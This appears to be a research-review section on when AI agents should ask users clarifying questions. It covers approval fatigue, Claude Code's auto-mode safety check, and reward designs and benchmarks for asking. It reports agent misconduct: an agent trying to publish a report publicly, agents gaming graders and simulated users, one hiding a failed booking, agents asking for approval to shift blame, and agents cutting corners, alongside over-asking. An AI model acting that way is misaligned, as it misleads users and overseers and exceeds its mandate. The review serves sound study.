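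People who stop approving each action may still be watching. In its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests they had changed how they supervised it. Watching works well when an agent spends ten minutes on the wrong path, but it doesn't help if the agent deletes a folder in half a second.

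Claude Code also stops on its own to clarify what the user wants, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a blog post about the study, the software company Cosmic says that on the most complex tasks the agent asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns, while people interrupted it in 7.1%. Anthropic warns that the agent may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

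### Ignored alerts in hospitals

Doctors experienced approval fatigue long before programmers did. Prescribing software warns them about allergies, doses and drug interactions, and they can usually override the warnings. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed earlier studies in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts.

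Many of these overrides are sensible. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) found that clinicians overrode about 53% of alerts. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged about half of them appropriate. A doctor may know, for example, that a patient has taken two drugs together for years without trouble. In the other half, clinicians dismissed warnings that probably deserved attention.

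The hospital figures support the general point that when most warnings don't matter, even trained professionals dismiss some that do. That point applies to agents, but the rates don't. A doctor who overrides an alert is sticking to their own decision and can explain it, whereas a manager who approves an agent's request is accepting the agent's decision and may know little about it. The manager may therefore have more reason to read the request closely, but less knowledge to judge it with.

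### Questions that people can answer

One way to reduce the burden is to ask easier questions. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) studied robots that learn a reward function by showing people two movements and asking which they prefer. A popular method at the time chose the question expected to rule out the most candidate reward functions. If a robot were learning how fast to move, and every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second were equally likely, it might ask whether the person preferred 4.9 or 5.1. An accurate answer would rule out half the possible speeds, but nobody can see the difference between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second.

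This method's ideal question provably asks a person to choose between two identical movements. The method favours questions whose answers are hard to predict, and that choice is as unpredictable as a coin toss. In practice, the method worked only because the robot's search usually failed to find the ideal question.

Bıyık and colleagues instead used information gain, which they wrote as a difference between two kinds of uncertainty:

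information gain = H(x) − Σ b(θ) · H(x | θ)

H(x) is the robot's uncertainty about which answer x the person will give. The second term is the person's own uncertainty when answering, averaged over everything they might want. Suppose the robot thinks two possible answers are equally likely, so the first term is 1 bit. If the person can't tell the options apart, the second term is also 1 bit, and the robot learns nothing by asking. If the person is sure of the answer, the robot gains the full bit. If the person has a 90% chance of choosing the option they really prefer, the robot gains about 0.53 bits.

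An agent that maximizes information gain can still ask a question whose answer wouldn't change its action, but it will avoid questions that people can't answer. In tests with 15 people using simulations and 12 using a physical robot, each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order. They found the information-gain questions easier in every test. In the two simulations where the researchers compared the final behavior, people also preferred what the robot learned from those questions.

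*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from the fact that people can't attend to everything when they teach. Someone who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee may keep it away from a laptop but forget about keeping it away from people. The robot uses the demonstrations to work out which aspects of the task the person neglected. It then asks about movements that differ in those aspects and tells the person what to look at.

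In simulations, targeting questions this way led to results 13% better than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. The largest advantage was 30.8%, after four questions in one kitchen task. The targeting therefore helped most when the robot had asked few questions, which is also when it saves people the most effort.

Twelve people then answered questions about the coffee task, with and without the targeting and the explanations. Targeting and explanations each improved what the robot learned, and they worked better together. The explanations also reduced the workload that people reported, but targeting by itself had no effect on it. In the manager's case, an agent might therefore do well to explain why it is asking. For example, it could say that it knows which drafts are out of date and is unsure only about the reports from earlier years.

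Explanations can also narrow people's attention too much. One participant wasn't sure how much weight to give the highlighted aspect compared with the others, and another preferred to balance them all. In simulations where one aspect was unclear, explanations helped at first, but results declined as the robot kept asking about that aspect and learned nothing about how to balance it against the rest. In the user study, Merker and colleagues gave the robot a correct list of what was unclear. In ordinary use, the robot would have to estimate that list and would sometimes be wrong.

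### When to stop

Bıyık and colleagues also worked out when a robot should stop asking questions. The robot finds the question for which information gain minus the cost of asking is largest, and stops if that difference is negative.

This rule looks only one question ahead, yet it is provably optimal for a robot that aims to gain information. Answers overlap, so on average a question adds no more information after other questions than it would alone. If no single question is worth asking now, no series of questions is either. For an agent that cares about the results of its actions, a series can be worth asking even when no single question is. In the earlier example with four readings of "old", one answer was worth nothing and two together were worth 10.

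The proof also assumes that a question costs the same whether the agent asks it alone or together with others. Interruptions break this assumption. Suppose a first question gains 0.5 and costs 0.6 in the same units, mostly because it interrupts the manager. A second question, asked while she is already paying attention, gains 0.4 and costs 0.1. The rule rejects the first question and stops, even though asking both would gain 0.9 and cost 0.7.

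### Asking in batches and within a budget

Asking several questions at once can save time. In the example at the start of this section, the manager lost about 43 minutes to 20 separate questions. If the agent asked them all together, she would spend a little over three minutes answering and two minutes returning to her budget. The drawback is that the agent has to hold its first question until it has the last. She is also more likely to skim a long list, so batching doesn't increase the number of questions she can answer carefully.

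The best way to batch questions may be to ask the user to approve a plan. In OpenAI's example of the London trip, the user gives one approval at the start instead of one for each booking. Users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its permission prompts, which suggests that they consider plans more carefully, although this isn't a controlled comparison. Even if the plan is good, a user who approves it at the start can't catch a mistake that the agent makes while carrying it out.

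A budget is simpler. If the manager can answer 20 questions a day carefully, her firm could limit the agent to that number. In the illustrative calculation, this raises the share of dangerous decisions that she catches from 10% to 80%. But on a day when the agent has to move the whole archive to a new drive, it may face 40 risky decisions and use up its budget on the first 20. Leaving the rest of the work until the next day is then safer than guessing.

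### Keeping questions for what can't be undone

Agents could be more selective and ask only when a mistake would be serious and permanent. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents using its models were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, someone who can answer 20 questions a day carefully could review every irreversible action of an agent that takes 2,500 actions a day. The estimate is rough because Claude judged each action in isolation. It is also an average, so an agent that mostly emails customers would need to ask far more questions.

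Auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code sorts actions in a similar way. The agent can read and search files freely, and it can edit files within the project because people can review and reverse those changes. A language model checks most other actions before they happen. It receives the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

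If the model blocks an action, the agent first looks for a safer way to do the job, and it may also ask the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and hands the decision to a person. In one case at Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. According to Anthropic, auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do.

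This greatly reduces interruptions. In a test on 10,000 real actions by its employees, Anthropic found that the check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of harmless ones. Cursor, which makes a competing programming tool with a similar check, reports that about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at least once. Some of its business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked.

The check is less reliable when the agent tries to do more than its user asked for. It let through 17% of 52 real actions of this kind. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a set of code changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite their history. The agent in the shared folder could make the same mistake with "remove the old reports". Even if a check reliably detects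 deletions, sometimes the only way to find out whether the user meant a particular one is to ask her.

Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise switch off all prompts, but arguably worse for anyone who reads every prompt carefully. Evidence from real use suggests that few people do. Among sessions the company's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have used auto mode unless the user had already chosen another setting. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

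### Who loses when an agent guesses

An agent that asks fewer questions saves its users time, but its mistakes may harm people other than those whose time it saves. In the shared folder case, a guess spares the manager an interruption but puts her colleague's audit at risk. Guessing can also serve some users worse than others, because an agent that goes by what most people want will be wrong mostly about people who want something else.

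Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, model this second problem. Each user has n yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups. The groups start with opposite preferences, and each person's preferences then have a small chance of flipping. The agent knows how common each pattern is but not which group a user belongs to. It asks about k preferences and guesses the rest. The user's result is

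U = n − k − B

where B is the number of wrong guesses. A question therefore costs a user as much as a wrong guess does.

Suppose 100 managers each have ten fixed preferences about how the agent should tidy their folders. Of these, 95 share one set, and the other five want the opposite on every point. Each manager gets one point for every preference the agent meets and loses one for every question they have to answer. If the agent asks nothing and follows the majority, 95 managers get 10 and five get 0, for an average of 9.5. If it asks each manager one question, it learns which group they belong to and everyone gets 9. Following the majority gives a better average, but the agent gets every preference wrong for the same five people every time.

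In this simple case, asking raises the average only if the minority's share multiplied by n, the number of preferences each person has, is more than 1. For a minority of 5%, n must be more than 20. The smaller the minority, the less reason an agent that maximizes the average has to find out who belongs to it. Park and colleagues point out that unusual preferences can correlate with race, gender or income.

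A designer who cares about inequality can give more weight to people who do badly. One standard measure multiplies everyone's results together, so a single zero makes the product zero. By that measure, the agent should ask all 100 managers, even though the 95 in the majority would each be answering a question that doesn't benefit them.

The researchers also tested the idea on the sushi preferences of 5,000 people, who had each ranked ten kinds. The agent had to work out which kinds were in each person's top two, and the penalty for asking a question was 0.3 times the penalty for a wrong guess. The average result was best with four questions. With a strong aversion to inequality, the best number rose to nine, and with a still stronger aversion it was best to ask about all ten. One or two questions brought no improvement on average, so an agent that looked only one question ahead would never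 have asked any.

More concern for the worst-off users doesn't always raise the best number of questions. In the theoretical model, as that concern grows, the best number in some cases rises at first and then falls back to zero. If everyone's preferences can flip, some user may disagree with every guess the agent makes. After k questions, that user has n − k wrong guesses and a result of 0 for any k, so asking can't improve the worst possible result. In the sushi data, each question carries a smaller penalty, and the same user would get 0.7k, which rises with every question.

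Park and colleagues acknowledge that questions burden some people more than others, although the model treats the burden as equal. Each question is a greater burden for a manager who types with difficulty or is working in her third language than for her colleagues. If she also has unusual preferences, she loses more than they do whether the agent guesses or asks.

### What developers tell their models

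AI companies' published rules for their models treat human control and human attention differently. OpenAI's Model Spec is the most specific about when a model should ask questions. It calls for agreeing on the scope in advance and warns against trivial confirmations.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, by Askell and Carlsmith with contributions from others, makes safety the first priority, meaning that a model should not undermine appropriate human oversight of AI. That priority doesn't settle how often a model should ask what its user meant, because an agent can guess wrongly without undermining anyone's ability to correct it. Anthropic says that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. It also says that effective oversight requires people to be able to intervene when it matters, not to approve every action.

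Microsoft released a draft code of conduct for its own AI models in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft centres on human control and is meant to guide the company's models from 2027. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) adds that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task, and that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. If those rules required the manager's approval for a deletion and she never replied, the agent would have to leave the old reports in place.

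## How language-model agents are trained to ask, and how well they do it

OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to ask when a task is ambiguous, but a written rule helps only if the model is trained to follow it. Ordinary training tends to reward answers more than questions. In 2026, several research groups designed rewards for good questions, and others measured how often agents ask when their instructions are incomplete.

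### Why ordinary training discourages questions

Developers usually train a language model partly on preference comparisons, in which a rater chooses between two replies to the same request. The rater doesn't see how the conversation would have continued after either reply.

Suppose raters compare two replies to the manager's request to "remove the old reports". One says the agent has deleted the six outdated drafts, and the other asks which files she means. If 80% of raters take "old" to mean the drafts, most of them will prefer the first reply because the job looks finished. The question then loses about four comparisons in five, whether a wrong deletion would take ten minutes to fix or ruin an audit.

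There is little direct evidence for this explanation. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* that models learn mainly to answer, and that existing training data rewards fluent wording more than a question's ability to reduce uncertainty, but they don't test these claims. Users' ratings in *CharacterFlywheel* favoured final answers over clarifying questions, which provides some support.

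Training a model on examples of clarifying questions doesn't always teach it to ask them. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 1,300 conversations that included such questions. The model gave better answers afterwards but never asked a question.

One remedy is to judge a reply by what happens next. According to Li and colleagues, Michael Zhang, Bradley Knox and Eunsol Choi had earlier simulated the turns that would follow each reply and used them to decide which reply was better. In the manager's case, a rater would then compare asking one question and deleting the right files with guessing and being wrong a fifth of the time.

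### Rewarding the difference an answer makes

Li and colleagues' method, CIGAsk, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many replies and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. In the main experiment, the model answers questions about company accounts. For example, a user asks for the "operating loss carryforward amount" when the table has one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. A second language model, GPT-4o, plays the user and has access to the intended year.

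The model earns reward in three ways:

- Its final answer earns up to 1, depending on how closely the words match the correct answer.
- Each question earns a reward that depends on how much the user's reply raises the likelihood of the correct answer.
- Asking about an ambiguous request earns a bonus of 0.3. Asking about a clear request, or failing to ask about an ambiguous one, loses 0.3.

To score a question, a frozen copy of the starting model estimates the probability of the correct answer y* with the user's reply in the conversation and again with the reply removed:

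gain = log P(y* | with the reply) − log P(y* | without the reply)

The reward for the question is 0.3 times this gain. Suppose the model asks which period the user means, and the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 80%. The gain is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, so the reward is 0.42. If the model asks "Could you provide more context?" and the user repeats the request, the probability barely changes and the reward is almost zero.

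The copy that scores the questions has to stay frozen because otherwise the scoring would change as the model learned. When Li and colleagues let the model being trained score its own questions, it asked about only 23% of ambiguous requests.

| Method, using Qwen2.5-7B | Answer score (0 to 1) | Asked about ambiguous requests | Asked about clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers at once | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
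| Always asks first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| ReAct (chooses when to ask, no training) | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Learns from examples | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk without the 0.3 bonus and penalties | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| CIGAsk without the reward for useful replies | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The untrained model asked more often about clear requests than about ambiguous ones, so letting it choose whether to ask didn't help it ask at the right times. In CIGAsk, the bonus and penalties mostly taught the model when to ask, and the reward for useful replies mostly improved the questions.

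CIGAsk still asks many unnecessary questions. About 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so out of 100 requests, the model would ask for clarification on roughly 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones. About three in five of the requests it asked about would therefore be clear. The result depends heavily on the starting model. With the same training, Gemma-2-9B asked for clarification on 81% of ambiguous requests and 3% of clear ones.

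### Charging for questions and penalizing silence

In *PACT*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated household robot that helps people over several days. Before it acts, the robot can ask what the person is trying to do or what help they need. Its reward depends on whether it asks and on whether it would have been right without asking:

| | The robot would have been right | The robot would have been wrong |
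|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | 1 | −1 |
| Asks first | −c | 1 − c |

Here c is the charge for a question. If p is the probability that the robot would be wrong, asking earns p − c on average, and acting without asking earns 1 − 2p. Asking is better when

p > (1 + c) / 3

Even if c is zero, the robot should ask only if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being wrong, because an unnecessary question earns nothing, while acting correctly without asking earns 1.

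Under this reward, the agent in the manager's folder would delete the drafts without asking, because it is 80% sure she means them. It would do this even if a mistake destroyed the files her colleague needs for an audit, since every mistake subtracts 1, however serious.

He and colleagues also trained a version with separate penalties for asking a question and making a mistake. That robot does best if it asks whenever the chance of a mistake is greater than the penalty for a question divided by the penalty for a mistake. If a mistake is penalized 100 times as much as a question, the robot should ask when it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong. This is much closer to the value-of-information rule, but the designers have to set the penalty for a mistake in advance.

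Both trained versions generally worked out people's needs better than robots that never asked, and they asked fewer questions than a robot that had only seen a few examples in its prompt. They often asked a lot at first and less as they learned about the person. All the robots had a daily limit on questions, so none could ask freely.

The study's efficiency measure also favours robots that ask fewer questions. It divides accuracy by 1 plus the number of questions per step. A robot that never asks and is right 60% of the time scores 0.60. One that asks at every second step and is right 80% of the time scores 0.53, although it makes half as many mistakes.

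### Rewarding questions that cover a checklist

In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) reward a model for finding out everything on a hidden checklist. They start with an exam question that has a known answer, such as a medical case, and have a language model remove details that the answer depends on. Those details, such as the patient's age and whether the pain came on suddenly, become the checklist. A variant keeps all the details but adds confident false claims, which the model has to correct before it answers.

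A larger language model plays the user and scores each turn:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Gives a final answer before the last turn | −2 |
| Asks about nothing on the checklist | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the checklist | 0.8 |
| Asks about the whole checklist | 1 |
| Answers correctly on the last turn | 1 |
| Answers wrongly on the last turn | −1 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2 |

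Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way. Its accuracy on questions with missing details rose from 33% to 62%. In 68% of cases, up from 21%, it obtained every missing detail before answering. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, two much stronger models from 2025, got every detail in only about 12% of cases. Gemini still answered 57% of the questions correctly, presumably because it could often guess what was missing.

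The training also made the model ask when it didn't need to. On a separate set of clear tasks, the original model always answered directly, while the version trained on missing details answered directly 62.5% of the time and the version trained on false claims 50% of the time. These scores are all multiples of one-eighth, which suggests that the set was very small, so the exact drop is uncertain. But a drop is plausible, because every training example had something wrong with it, so answering at once was never the right choice. When a question did contain a false claim, the version trained on false claims also asked unnecessary follow-up questions 46% of the time.

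### Comparing a question with carrying on

Checklists and likelihoods give indirect estimates of whether a question helps. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures this directly by running the same task with and without the question.

The training works as follows:

1. Pause a simulated task and list what the agent could ask about, such as the travel date or the budget.
2. Finish the task several times with one of these questions and several times without it, keeping the user's goal the same.
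3. Subtract the average score without the question from the average score with it. The difference is the question's value.
4. Train a small "controller" program to predict this value, and use the scores to train the agent itself.
5. Repeat with the updated agent.

The agent can still ask its own questions in the runs without the chosen question, so the difference between runs with and without it shows what the chosen question adds to what the agent would have done anyway. The value of a question can also change during training. For example, asking about the budget doesn't help an agent that ignores the answer, but it may help once the agent learns to use it. When Huang and colleagues stopped updating the controller after its initial training, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points in the six tests where they tried this.

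After training, the agent asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero. With the small model Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten tests. Its success rate in a travel-planning test was 64%, compared with 27% for the untrained model and 50% for the next-best method. In an airline customer-service test, it raised the success rate from 24% to 35%. Its lead was much smaller in some tests, such as the telecom test, where it scored 24.9% and the next-best method 24.2%, a gap smaller than the variation between runs.

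The experiment also supports the theoretical case against using information gain as the target. Huang and colleagues used an estimate of information gain to choose which questions to try during training. Compared with no such guidance, this improved results in four tests but reduced success by 3.3 points in the airline test and 2.0 in the telecom test. They suggest that informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed for the task.

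CLEAT requires replaying the same moment with the same user many times. This is easy in a simulation but impossible with a real manager, who will remember the question and may have changed her mind.

### What the rewards can teach by accident

A model can learn to ask questions that impress a grader without helping the user. Deng and colleagues trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of a customer-service agent. When the reward was another language model's rating of each question, the agent's success rate on airline tasks fell from 14.3% with no questions to 8.0%. When the reward was based on how much the reply raised the likelihood of the user's true goal, the success rate rose to 17.3%, with fewer than half as many questions. The fall to 8.0% amounts to only about three of the 50 airline tasks, and the two rewards produced the same success rate on retail tasks.

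Li and colleagues observed two other failures. Their model sometimes answered its own question without waiting for the user, and sometimes restated the request instead of asking anything. The failure rate roughly doubled without the bonus and penalties for when to ask. Both failures could mislead someone who judged an agent by counting its questions.

The model can also exploit the simulated user. Deng and colleagues say that if the simulated user reveals its whole goal in reply to any vague question, the model learns to collect the reward without learning to ask well. They therefore used a simulated user that gave details only in reply to specific, relevant questions. They don't report how often the exploit occurred.

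Other side effects are plausible, but these studies didn't test for them. If the rewards in the checklist method simply add up over a conversation, a model gets 1 for asking about two missing details together and 1.6 for asking about them one at a time, which could teach it to interrupt people more often than necessary. It might also learn to produce what a particular grader scores highly. The three grading models that Zhao and colleagues compared agreed at least 96% of the time on whether a final answer was right, but only 60% to 80% of the time on how to score the steps before it.

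An agent might also learn to ask in order to shift responsibility. Suppose training penalizes a harmful deletion only if the user didn't approve it. The agent could then avoid the penalty by asking "Shall I go ahead?" before every risky step, even when the user can't judge the answer. To test for this, researchers could use cases where the user's answer gives the agent no useful information, and check whether it asks more often when approval cancels the penalty.

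All four training methods remove one reason for the agent to steer the user, because they fix the user's goal or the correct answer before the agent asks anything. This protection could disappear if a company later trained the same agent on real users' approval. For example, Williams and colleagues trained an agent on simulated users' ratings, and it learned to hide a failed booking by asking for more information.

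### How agents handle incomplete instructions

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested agents on longer tasks. They took tasks that agents could at least partly complete and removed details about the goal, the constraints, the source of the data or the context. They then ran agents on each new version to see whether the missing detail mattered. On some versions every attempt failed, on others the results varied, and on others the agents worked out what was missing. The final set has 285 versions, made up of 100 tasks that use online tools, 85 office tasks and 100 programming tasks.

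Each model attempted each version three times, with and without a way to ask a simulated user. The table shows how often each model asked when it could, and how many percentage points this added to the share of versions it completed at least once.

| Model | Online tools | Office tasks | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Asked in 97%, +32.0 | Asked in 87%, +6.5 | Asked in 81%, +22.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Asked in 73%, +31.0 | Asked in 48%, +7.1 | Not tested |
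| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Asked in 73%, +32.0 | Asked in 79%, +5.9 | Asked in 11%, 0.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Asked in 63%, +26.0 | Asked in 18%, +4.8 | Asked in 12%, +4.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Asked in 50%, +21.0 | Asked in 32%, +4.2 | Asked in 0%, −1.0 |

A language model then checked the attempts that included at least one question for mistakes. It judged that GPT-5.2 had over-asked in 38% of these attempts, more than any other model. Gemini 3 Flash had under-asked in 31% and Gemini 3 Pro in 27%, compared with 25% for each Claude model and 21% for GPT-5.2. These figures understate under-asking because they leave out every attempt in which the agent asked nothing, including all of Gemini 3 Flash's attempts at the programming tasks.

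In the programming tasks, GPT-5.2's extra questions helped raise its success rate from 69% to 91%, the highest of any model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest success rate without asking, 79%, and did no better when it could ask. In the tasks with online tools, the two models gained equally from asking, but Sonnet asked far fewer questions. Frequent asking can therefore reflect poor judgment in one kind of task and a real need for information in another.

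A sentence in the instructions can also change how often an agent asks. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to answer questions, or that the user was a busy executive it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. Across 300 attempts, it asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second. Questions raised its average progress on the tasks by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the executive. A company can therefore make an agent ask less without retraining it, but some of the lost questions will be useful.

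Vague instructions can be harder for agents to handle than incomplete ones. Pu and colleagues found that an agent told to use "the file" may confidently assume a particular file is meant, while a missing detail may prompt it to ask. The manager's instruction about "old reports" is the more dangerous kind because it is vague but sounds complete.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), another test from Scale AI, agents discover the problems only as they work. A programming task might turn out to contain two contradictory requirements, for example. The score combines precision P, the share of the agent's questions that address a real problem, with recall R, the share of the problems that it asks about:

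Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a task has four problems. An agent that asks ten questions and finds all four has a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 1, for a score of 0.57. An agent that asks one question and finds one problem has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, for a score of 0.40. An agent therefore can't earn a high score by asking about everything or by asking almost nothing.

Agents failed on the benchmark in three ways. Some were confident in a wrong belief and didn't notice that anything was missing. Others expressed a lot of uncertainty but made the mistake anyway. The rest asked broad, imprecise questions and didn't correct themselves. Training a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward based on Ask-F1 improved both its questions and its success rate, and the improvement carried over to other types of tasks. This suggests the model learned something general about noticing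 problems it couldn't solve alone.

### When an answer comes too late

An agent can ask the right question too late for the answer to help. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this with 84 of the incomplete tasks from LHAW. They didn't let the agents ask, but supplied the missing detail after an agent had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions it needed with full instructions.

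The table shows the share of online-tool tasks that agents completed in at least one of three attempts.

| When the agent got the missing detail | The goal was unclear | The source of the data was unclear |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

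An explanation of the goal lost most of its value between 10% and 30% of the way through a task. Learning the source of the data remained somewhat useful until about halfway, probably because agents could explore and partly work it out. A very late answer about the data was worse than none, perhaps because it disrupted work the agent had nearly finished.

The paper's summary says that any answer after the halfway point is worse than never asking, but its results don't fully support this. In programming tasks with a missing constraint, agents succeeded 56% of the time if they never learned it and 68% if they learned it after 90% of the work. Some groups in the study were also small, with as few as five combinations of task and model.

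Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a simple model. Let C(t) be the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depend on the missing detail. The value of an answer at time t is then at most

value at the start × (1 − C(t))

If three-quarters of the actions so far depend on the detail, at most a quarter of the answer's original value remains. The model assumes the agent can't undo those actions. If the agent had archived the manager's files instead of erasing them, a late answer could still be useful.

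The researchers also ran 300 sessions of incomplete office tasks in which three models could choose when to ask. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through. In most cases, this was too late for a question about the goal. Every task had a missing detail, so asking in about half of the sessions isn't clearly too much, though Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2's rate over-asking.

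In LHAW's office tasks, the same three models asked in 87%, 79% and 32% of attempts. Both studies drew on the same set of office tasks but used different samples and agent setups. How often a model asks therefore depends a great deal on how researchers run the test.

### Patient users and task scores

The models in these two studies date from late 2025, and companies have since released much stronger ones that may ask more often or less often. Somewhat newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, also failed to ask in many scenarios in the ASPI security experiment.

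Nearly all of these results also come from simulated users that have a clear goal and always answer truthfully. Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o, which had played the user during training, with a model of only 3 billion parameters. The smaller model's answers matched its assigned goal in only one of the eight conversations checked. In one case, its goal was to ask about selling and administrative expenses, but it answered "research and development". An agent trained with this simulated user asked questions on 46% of ambiguous requests, down from 87%, and its answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.677. Real people who answer carelessly during training might likewise train an agent to ask less.

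These tests also don't show whether agents that ask more manipulate people less. HumanAgencyBench, a 2025 test by Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues, scores assistants separately on asking clarifying questions and on avoiding manipulation of users' values. Anthropic's models supported human agency most across the test's six measures but did worst at avoiding such manipulation. So an assistant that does well overall can still influence people in ways it shouldn't, though this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking.

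Most of the tests count finished tasks and don't measure harm. Suppose two agents each tidy 70 out of 100 shared folders correctly. In the other 30, one leaves the files alone because it is unsure, and the other deletes the wrong ones. Both agents have a success rate of 70%, even though one destroyed files. Pu and colleagues noticed that some agents' attempts at incomplete tasks cut corners or removed restrictions, but they don't report how often this happened.
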